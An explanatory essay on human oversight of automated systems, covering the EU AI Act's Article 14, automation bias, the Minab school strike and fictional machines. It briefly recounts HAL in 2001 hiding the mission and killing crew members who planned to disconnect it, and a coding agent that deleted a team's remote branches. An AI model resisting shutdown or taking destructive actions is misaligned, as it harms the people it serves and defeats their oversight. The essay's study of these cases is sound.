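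Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No court has yet applied Article 14, so the best guide to whether people can do what it requires is how well they have overseen systems already in use.

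### What overseers must be able to do

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do several things.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do. They can learn the limits that a provider knows about and explains, but some limits emerge only in use. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. This happened especially with rare cancers and unusual patients that its training had not adequately covered. Watson's providers assumed that doctors would catch its errors, but many doctors lacked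 the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

Overseers must also be able to detect anomalies, which pilots and programmers often miss when no alarm sounds. Practice can help. For example, Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to airport X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Such practice may help less with checking credit scores, because a clerk may have no idea what a wrong score looks like, whereas a screener knows what a gun looks like.

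Next, they must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the easiest duty to satisfy and probably the least useful, because a notice on the screen could make every user aware of the bias without changing what they do. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, clinicians followed wrong advice even after being warned that the system was unreliable. Letting people encounter a system's failures during training may work better, since the EDPS says this can make them less prone to the bias.

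The duty to interpret the output correctly is harder to meet than it looks. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. A clinician can therefore understand what a system recommends, and why, without noticing that the recommendation is wrong.

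Overseers must be able to override the system, and their ability to do so often depends more on their employer than on the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they were overworked and had little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

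The last duty is to be able to stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". This is realistic for hiring software if the company still has people who can read applications. It is much harder for a fast-moving machine, and in both cases someone must first notice that something is wrong.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But two people who look at the same poor photograph, knowing that the system has reported a match, will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second check adds less protection than it seems to. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule where they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the uses where a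 false match can do the most harm.

### Could a court prove that someone was unaware?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. A provider that breaches it could face a large fine, so someone must be able to show that a breach occurred. Awareness is a state of mind, but courts already rule on states of mind, such as whether a defendant intended a crime.

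Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not meet its duty just by printing a warning in the manual, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. They suggest that a court could treat actual automation bias as evidence of a breach. But a single wrong decision rarely proves bias. A clerk who accepts a bad recommendation may have trusted the computer too much, or may have checked the case carefully and made an honest mistake. To tell which happened, an investigator needs many decisions or an experiment that recreates the clerk's work, which would be slow and expensive.

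They think expert testimony is the most practical evidence. A psychologist could examine what the overseers had been told and how long they spent on each decision. If the records show that a clerk approved a 20-page file in four seconds, the clerk didn't read it. A clerk who took ten minutes could still have been biased, so this method would mostly catch the worst cases.

Proving that someone wrongly followed a machine is also hard when people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects job candidates for interview. Its provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but picking one more woman would have made the rates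 equal. An overseer might reasonably decide that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics.

The duty also falls on the provider alone, when it should fall at least partly on the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and what happens to staff who disagree with the computer. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read Article 26 together with the provider's duty and hold both companies responsible.

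Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers could protect themselves by making systems express doubt about their results. Overseers might then reject good recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. They would rather have the technical standards that accompany the Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. They mention testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to accept the expense. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that a draft standard on logging, transparency and oversight, prEN 18229-1, is in preparation. Somebody will still have to decide how many errors an effective overseer must catch. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that this is difficult without an agreed measure of "safe enough".

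### What the overseer's employer wants

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and others. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decisions, real power to overrule them, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. Article 14 deals with the first two conditions, and Article 26 deals with the third by requiring that overseers have authority, but neither covers the fourth.

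Intentions matter because an overseer can be able to correct a system and still have good reasons not to. From 2016 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and demanded money from many who appeared to have been overpaid. Staff were supposed to review the debts, but investigations found that many employees processed them without a proper check. Managers' targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

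The European Commission's research centre found a milder version of this problem in an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, the sort of people who will oversee high-risk systems under the AI Act. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from a system without that safeguard. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

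The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of both the system and its overseers. One such audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone isn't enough to tell whether officers trusted the system blindly. Suppose VioGén made 1,000 assessments, 100 of them wrong, and officers overruled 50. If they overruled only wrong assessments, they corrected half of the system's mistakes. If they overruled assessments at random, they corrected about five mistakes and introduced about 45 new ones. An auditor therefore needs to know which recommendations were wrong as well as how often officers overruled them.

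### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green, the best-known critic of these laws, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the overseeing that the policies expect. Second, the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because an agency can promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

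Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision. If it planned to rely on human overseers, it would need evidence that they could do the job. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

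The first half of this proposal is convincing. Agencies expect evidence that an algorithm works before they buy it, so it is odd to exempt the person who is supposed to make it safe. An agency could run a simple test by mixing 50 known errors into a realistic pile of cases and counting how many its staff find. If they found 40, the true detection rate would probably be between about 67% and 89%, which is imprecise but far better than an assumption. The agency would have to repeat the test after a major update to the algorithm, and staff who know they are being tested may do better than usual.

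If an algorithm with a mediocre overseer would make fewer mistakes than the present system, delaying it while the agency gathers evidence harms the people those mistakes affect. Officials working without an algorithm are also inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced, and nobody required proof that they were effective before giving them the job. A fair test would compare both arrangements. An agency might reasonably adopt the algorithm even if its overseers added nothing, but it should then say so instead of presenting them as a safeguard.

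Requiring democratic approval for every piece of software would also be burdensome. The requirement suits a tool that helps decide who goes to prison or loses their benefits, but few people would attend a hearing about software that sorts mail. Green's proposal is for governments, so it leaves out private employers and lenders, which the AI Act covers.

### Reasons to keep a person that have nothing to do with accuracy

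An overseer who catches few errors may still be worth having for other reasons, such as accountability. If nobody made a decision, nobody has to explain or answer for it. The need for accountability is a good reason to make a named official responsible for a system, but that official should be someone who can change or withdraw the system, rather than the clerk who approves its output.

Another reason to require human oversight is dignity. Many people think it is wrong for a machine to decide whether someone goes to prison or keeps their children, even if it decides as well as a judge would. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's concern with automation bias may reflect a similar choice to tolerate some human mistakes in order to keep power away from machines. They also point out that no outside standard exists for whether a legal decision is correct, since it can only be checked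 through another legal procedure. In court, then, a fair hearing is part of what makes the outcome right. But this argument supports oversight only if the judge gives the case real attention, because signing whatever the computer recommends does nothing for the defendant's dignity.

The strongest reason for requiring human oversight is that people should be able to contest a decision. An official who hears an appeal is much better placed to catch a mistake than one who watches a stream of recommendations. The appellant has a motive to find the mistake and often has information that the computer lacked, such as proof that a recorded debt belongs to somebody else. The official doesn't have to stay alert for rare errors, because the appeal points to the possible mistake. Appeals can't replace other checks, because they don't help people who never learn that an algorithm affected them or who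 don't have time to complain. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, likewise treats oversight as one layer of risk management that can't deal with every risk.

### How a nominal human becomes a loophole

Some laws apply only when no person is involved, which gives companies a reason to involve one as cheaply as possible. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises.

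A lender that decides on 100,000 applications a year would need almost 17,000 hours of work to give each one ten minutes of human attention, but only 278 hours to give each one ten seconds. If both count as human involvement, the lender can save more than 98% of the cost by choosing the ten-second review, which does applicants almost no good.

Wilson and colleagues call this *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, created the same incentive because it excluded systems in which a person played a part. They advise anyone who hears that a system has a "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

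European authorities have partly closed the loophole. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's highest court looked at the whole process of granting a loan. It held that an automated score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even when a person at the bank could choose differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet all the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

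The AI Act has a similar gap. A provider can classify its own system as not high-risk if, for example, the system only supports a human assessment in certain ways. Nobody has to check this classification before the system goes on sale, and the duty on automation bias applies only to high-risk systems. The Commission's draft guidelines partly address this. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), they state that adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn its output. This test is better than asking only whether a human is present, but the advisers in the Polish job centres could also formally overturn the output.

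### Human judgement and weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In international talks on autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments have called for *meaningful human control*, while the United States prefers the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise those levels of judgment. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so a commander may satisfy the policy without examining each target. Neither phrase specifies how much a person must know about a target or how long they must spend on it.

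The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested both ideas. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

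That is one target every 86 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't show that people had no time to think. Fifty reviewers who each worked 12 hours could have spent 36 minutes on each target, and planners may have studied some of them for years. At that pace, much depends on the number of reviewers and the quality of their information.

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show there was a wall between them by 2016, according to Air Force Times, and the school had its own website.

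#### What went wrong at Minab?

According to most accounts, American intelligence still listed the building as part of the base. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note never reached the people choosing targets. The accounts differ on how much to blame the AI.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. On this account, human review failed because the reviewers' information was wrong, much as Patriot crews could not save an aircraft that their software had mislabelled.

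The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account from CNN's sources. They said the targeting software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the officials who ignored the warnings were not the people who reviewed the target.

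*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed the strike on old intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The officials and Petraeus could both be right, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation without checking it makes the final decision and also relies too much on AI.

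Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

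The US government has not given a full account. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, alleged that schools in Iran were serving as launch sites for attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to the military's regional command in April. An official said the delay since then was because failures that went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps" needed further investigation, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

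The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the attackers had intended to hit the school building, and that missiles meant for the base had not struck it by accident (Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*). That finding is compatible with the accounts of outdated intelligence, because someone can deliberately aim at a building while mistaking it for something else. Whether such a mistake is a crime depends on what the attackers did to check. The lawyer Gabor Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing (Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*).

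#### Would meaningful human control have prevented it?

Wilson and colleagues cite the philosopher Linda Eggert, who raises problems with meaningful human control concerning compliance with the law, dignity and responsibility. The Minab strike illustrates all three. If Petraeus is right, a human made the decision, yet the missiles still hit a school. It is hard to see how that person's involvement gave the victims any dignity. Nine months later, the government had not publicly held anyone responsible.

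The reports on Minab suggest that the military needed better information and more checking, rather than another person who could reject targets. The reviewers could presumably have rejected this one, but they apparently lacked a recent image, the 2019 note and perhaps the time to look for either. Requiring only human approval would have changed nothing, but the children might have been saved if a rule had required someone to confirm each site's current use with recent evidence.

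If CNN's sources are right, people at Minab overrode software that was warning them to be cautious. Laws such as Article 14 give people the power to override a machine because lawmakers expect the person to be the more cautious of the two. Regulators made a similar assumption before Three Mile Island, when they expected that operators could only improve matters. A military could guard against this by requiring new evidence before anyone can dismiss certain warnings, though it would lose some genuine targets while it waited.

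It is less clear whether the strike would have happened without AI. The wrong label was years old, and analysts working by hand could have copied it onto a target list too. However, Semafor reported that Maven cut planning from hours or days to minutes. A slower campaign would have given people more chances to notice the school. A military could test whether its reviewers can keep up by mixing schools and clinics with outdated labels into a practice target list, running the exercise at wartime speed and counting how many the reviewers remove.

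## How accurately does fiction portray the control of complex machines?

Few people who write laws about human oversight have supervised a complex machine, and much of their picture of the job may come from films and novels. The roboticist Robin Murphy wrote in a column for the journal *Science Robotics* that "the more complex the machine, the less likely a human can directly manage it" (quoted in Sigfusson, 2018, *When It Comes to Robots, Science Is More Creative Than Hollywood*). She disagrees with the premise of *Pacific Rim* (2013) and its 2018 sequel that a bigger robot needs more operators. In the films, two telepathically linked pilots stand inside a robot about 250 feet tall, which copies every step and punch they make.

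### Why nobody could walk a giant robot

A giant robot that copied its pilot's movements would be hard to walk in, even though the pilot already knows how to walk. A leg swings roughly like a pendulum, and a pendulum's swing time grows with the square root of its length. A robot 42 times as tall as its pilot would therefore take about 6.5 times as long over each natural step (√42 ≈ 6.5). The pilot would have to walk in slow motion while balancing a body that topples at a different speed from their own.

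General Electric had related problems on a much smaller scale with Hardiman, a powered suit it developed for the US Army and Navy between 1965 and 1971. GE's *Do You Even Lift, Bro?* (2016) describes two skeletons, an inner one attached to the operator and an outer one that copied the inner one's movements and carried loads of up to 1,500 pounds. The operator was supposed to feel a twenty-fifth of the load, which was enough to keep them from using too much force and tearing a door off its hinges.

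The first arm met its design goals in 1969, according to *Final Report on Hardiman I Prototype for Machine Augmentation of Human Strength* (Fick and Makinson, 1971). The legs were much harder. Each arm worked independently, but all 12 leg joints affected each other during walking, and the controls had to switch between three modes depending on which feet were on the ground.

Each leg joint worked well alone. But if an operator tried to straighten a leg that was already fully extended, the inner skeleton caught on the outer one and pivoted, which sent a signal to bend the knee. As the machine sank, the operator instinctively pulled upwards, which made the knee fold faster. The operator could escape this only by moving down faster than the machine did.

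Running both legs together produced "violent and uncontrollable motion by the machine", and the engineers ran out of time and money before they could confirm why. When they clamped both feet down, too many powered joints were under active control and worked against each other. The proposed fix was to switch some of them off and let them follow the rest. GE never ran the complete suit, but an operator eventually made the legs walk by sitting on a seat and working them like bicycle pedals, while a tether held most of the weight and an assistant steadied the machine.

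Hardiman only partly supports Murphy's rule. Sigfusson reports that nobody could control the suit, but its arm worked. Mechanical stops greatly reduced one version of the folding problem, and Fick and Makinson expected better controls to fix much of the rest. GE also blames the suit's weight and power supply. The difficulty came from the number of joints that had to act together, which is different from size. One person can steer an enormous ship because it needs only a few commands.

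Murphy's alternative is a rider on a horse, who chooses the speed and direction while the horse works out where to put its feet. Howell (2018), in *The Robots in 'Pacific Rim Uprising' Could Use a Lesson from Real-Life*, notes that most riding, except dressage, is close to what Sheridan called supervisory control. According to Murphy's website, Robotics Through Science Fiction, a horse may also neigh to warn its rider of a snake, which is the kind of feedback Norman wanted from autopilots.

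Comparing the operator of a complex machine to a rider on a horse is a little too comforting. Someone operating a drone from another continent can't feel it hesitate and doesn't share its danger, as a rider does with a horse. Even a rider can't take over a stumbling horse's legs, so the horse has to be able to recover by itself.

### Cars, swarms and Asimov's laws

Murphy (2020), in *Autonomous cars in science fiction*, warns that people think of self-driving cars as like those in science fiction, which could be a problem. Stayton (2015), in *Driverless Dreams*, concludes that both real and imagined car automation mix human and machine control far more than people often recognise. A passenger who takes the word "driverless" literally would not expect a car to stop at a dark traffic light and wait for advice from a remote assistant.

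Writers of fiction also often give a crowd of robots a single controller. In *The Phantom Menace* (1999), Anakin Skywalker disables an army by destroying the ship that controls it. Murphy (2019) uses this example in *Swarms Fortnight* to show that a central controller is the most vulnerable part of such a system. Roboticists reserve the word "swarm" for large numbers of identical, simple robots with no central controller and no direct communication. Ants coordinate by leaving scent trails that other ants follow, and robots can do something similar.

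Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Kill Decision* (2019) praises Daniel Suarez's novel of that name, about killer drones that use chemical trails, as an accurate introduction to swarms. Murphy (2019), in *Prey (2002)*, thinks Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* gets the separate technologies right but combines them wrongly, since nobody knows how a swarm's simple rules could produce reasoning. A swarm avoids the fan-out problem because nobody directs its members one at a time, but the operator has less control over it. Suarez's drones don't use radio, which makes them hard to detect but also means they can't receive an order to stop.

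*What Will Robots Think of Us?* (Robotics Through Science Fiction, 2024) is about a robot's mental model of people, not an operator's mental model of the robot. It recommends two comic works, *The Murderbot Diaries* and *The Wrong Unit*, and notes that a robot's model of people can be wrong. The coding agent that misread an instruction and deleted a team's remote branches made this kind of mistake about its user.

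The best-known rules for controlling machines, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, also come from fiction. In 2009 Murphy and David Woods, who had earlier studied pilots' mode confusion with Nadine Sarter, proposed replacements for them. The table paraphrases both sets.

| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A robot must not harm people, or let them come to harm | People must not deploy a robot unless it and those working with it meet the highest standards of safety and ethics |
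| 2 | A robot must obey people, unless this breaks the first law | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles |
| 3 | A robot must protect itself, unless this breaks the first two laws | A robot must be able to protect itself, provided that it transfers control smoothly and keeps to the first two laws |

Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety, though his stories mostly show how hard the laws are to apply. Murphy and Woods thought responsibility belonged to the people who build, deploy and supervise the robot. They also objected that robots could not reliably understand language or recognise people. The objection about language has dated badly, but the one about recognising people has held up better. In 2018, nine years after they wrote, Uber's software never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

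The replacement third law matters most to operators. A robot should handle its own reflexes, because a remote operator may be tired, distracted or watching a delayed picture. Engineers have known since the 1960s how to let a person drive a robot while software blocks moves that would cause a collision. When the robot nears its limits, it should hand over control in a way the person can cope with. Uber's software failed to do this when it sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and so did the autopilot of Air France 447 when it disconnected without any message that the speed readings disagreed.

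The law doesn't specify how much warning is enough. Takeover experiments suggest that drivers may need more than half a minute to steady their steering, and a car can't give them that much warning of a sudden hazard. It has to deal with the hazard itself, so smooth transfers of control require a more capable machine. Murphy and Woods noticed this irony themselves.

### Four stories and the accidents they resemble

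In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and music. Each of its keepers knows their own part, but there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music develops gasping noises and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. Eventually they learn that the apparatus that repairs the Machine also needs repair.

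Forster anticipated two of Bainbridge's worries by more than 70 years: that later generations would never learn how the system works, and that nobody would be monitoring the alarm. He also foresaw that people would give up control for comfort. Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (2026) describes everything from robot vacuum cleaners to self-driving taxis as part of the same exchange, now happening gradually.

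In Forster's "The Machine Stops", everyone can tell that the Machine is failing, but nobody can repair it. The crew at Three Mile Island could have stopped the leak by closing one valve, but they didn't know there was a leak. Real operators also lose their skills less uniformly than Forster's characters do. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested still flew well by hand, though some lost track of where they were. Airlines also make their pilots practise, which nobody does in the story.

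In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, a technical fault sends American bombers an order to attack Moscow. Once past a certain point, the crews must ignore any spoken order to return, because an enemy could imitate the voice. This safeguard also keeps them from obeying a real recall. In the film, the president and then the lead pilot's wife plead with the pilot by radio, but he flies on.

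Real safeguards do fail like this. The operators at Three Mile Island cut off emergency water because they had been trained not to overfill the system, and Uber's software held back the brakes to avoid reacting to false alarms. However, the film's commanders have a clear view of what is happening, which real operators often lack. They soon know the order was a mistake, and they can watch the bombers' progress on a large screen. The film closes with a notice that, according to the Defense Department and the Air Force, their safeguards make such an accident impossible, but the people in the story trusted their safeguards too.

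Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) more accurately portrays how little a crew may understand about the computer it depends on. The computer, HAL, runs a spaceship with two astronauts awake on board. It predicts that a part will fail, but the astronauts test the part and find nothing wrong. When they plan to disconnect HAL, it kills everyone on board except one of the two, Dave Bowman. The film leaves HAL's motives open, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year explains that HAL's orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two men conflicted with its duty to report truthfully.

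The people who planned the mission thus created the conflict and kept the crew uninformed, much as Boeing left MCAS out of its pilots' manuals. Kubrick also shows the boredom that most films cut, as the astronauts jog, eat and play chess. They have a sensible way to test HAL's prediction that a part will fail, which is to put it back and see whether it does.

HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is unusually easy to diagnose because it talks in clear sentences and acts on purpose. MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did neither. After Bowman disconnects HAL, the film moves on to Jupiter without showing how he runs the ship alone, having mostly watched a computer run it.

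John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) opens with a missile officer who refuses to turn his launch key in what turns out to be a drill. Because 22% of the crews fail to launch, officials replace them with a computer. They reason like Bainbridge's designer, who considers people unreliable and so tries to remove them. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger of the North American air defence command, NORAD, loved the message "don't get humans out of the loop". Hartinger told the writers there had been real false alarms.

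The plot of *WarGames* suggests that human control is worth having when people have independent evidence to check the machine against. A teenager breaks into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game, and NORAD's screens show a Soviet attack that isn't happening. The generals still decide whether to launch, and they nearly retaliate because they believe the screens. They wait long enough to contact bases that should have been destroyed, and people there answer. The people who reviewed the Minab target apparently had too little evidence of this kind. The film is less useful on how such errors usually arise. Its crisis starts with an intruder, whereas in a real organisation the cause might be staff cuts or a lost note about an old building.

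These omissions arise because film-makers put the plot before technical accuracy, as Endres and Frieß observe in *Fiction meets fact*. Machines on screen therefore either work flawlessly or fail in ways that move the story along. A lamp that shows the command sent to a valve, or a night shift on which nothing happens, offers little drama. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) reports that machine learning seldom features even in science fiction about AI, so readers meet many scheming computers but few that are usually right and occasionally, confidently wrong.

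### Did a film change American policy?

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Four days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later Vessey replied that "the problem is much worse than you think". According to Kaplan (2016), the question prompted a series of studies that led to a classified directive on computer security 15 months later.

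The evidence that Reagan asked the question is fairly good. Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, he says in a passage quoted in The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016). Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, also told MEL Magazine that Reagan later mentioned the film to a group of congressmen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) often makes stronger claims about the film's influence, but it takes the story of the question from Kaplan, so it isn't independent evidence. It also reports that members of Congress watched clips during hearings on anti-hacking legislation. This shows that somebody thought the film would help make the case, though the audience may already have agreed.

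It is harder to show that policy would have been different without the film. Warner (2015) traces that policy back to 1965 in *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government*. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the screenwriters, had been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years. The film most likely contributed by bringing his neglected warning to the attention of a president who could demand an answer within a week.

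The White House directive also addressed only some of what the film was about. It concerns the security of telecommunications and computer systems, whereas Hartinger's favourite message was about keeping people involved in decisions to launch. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, told MEL Magazine that the government put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but he gave no evidence. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union at all. As a former aide, he might be expected to say so, but Reagan's views on both were much older than the film.

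The researcher David Kirby uses the term "the WarGames effect" for films that scientists help to make, hoping to frighten people into action. His other examples include *Contagion*, about a pandemic, and two films about objects from space hitting the Earth. Such examples are easy to collect because somebody noticed the result, but we can't tell from them how many alarming films changed nothing.

Fiction may also shape what the public expects, but one piece of evidence for this is only an anecdote. Popular Science's *Robots Are Strong* describes readers' reactions to an article about the ethics of robot cars. Some brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Others thought the cars should simply obey Asimov's First Law, or predicted that they would be too infallible to have fatal collisions. These readers may have learned their expectations from fiction, or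 they may have used a familiar story to express a view they already held. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a film about a flawless self-driving car to a randomly chosen half of a group of drivers, then comparing how often the two halves check the road in a simulator.
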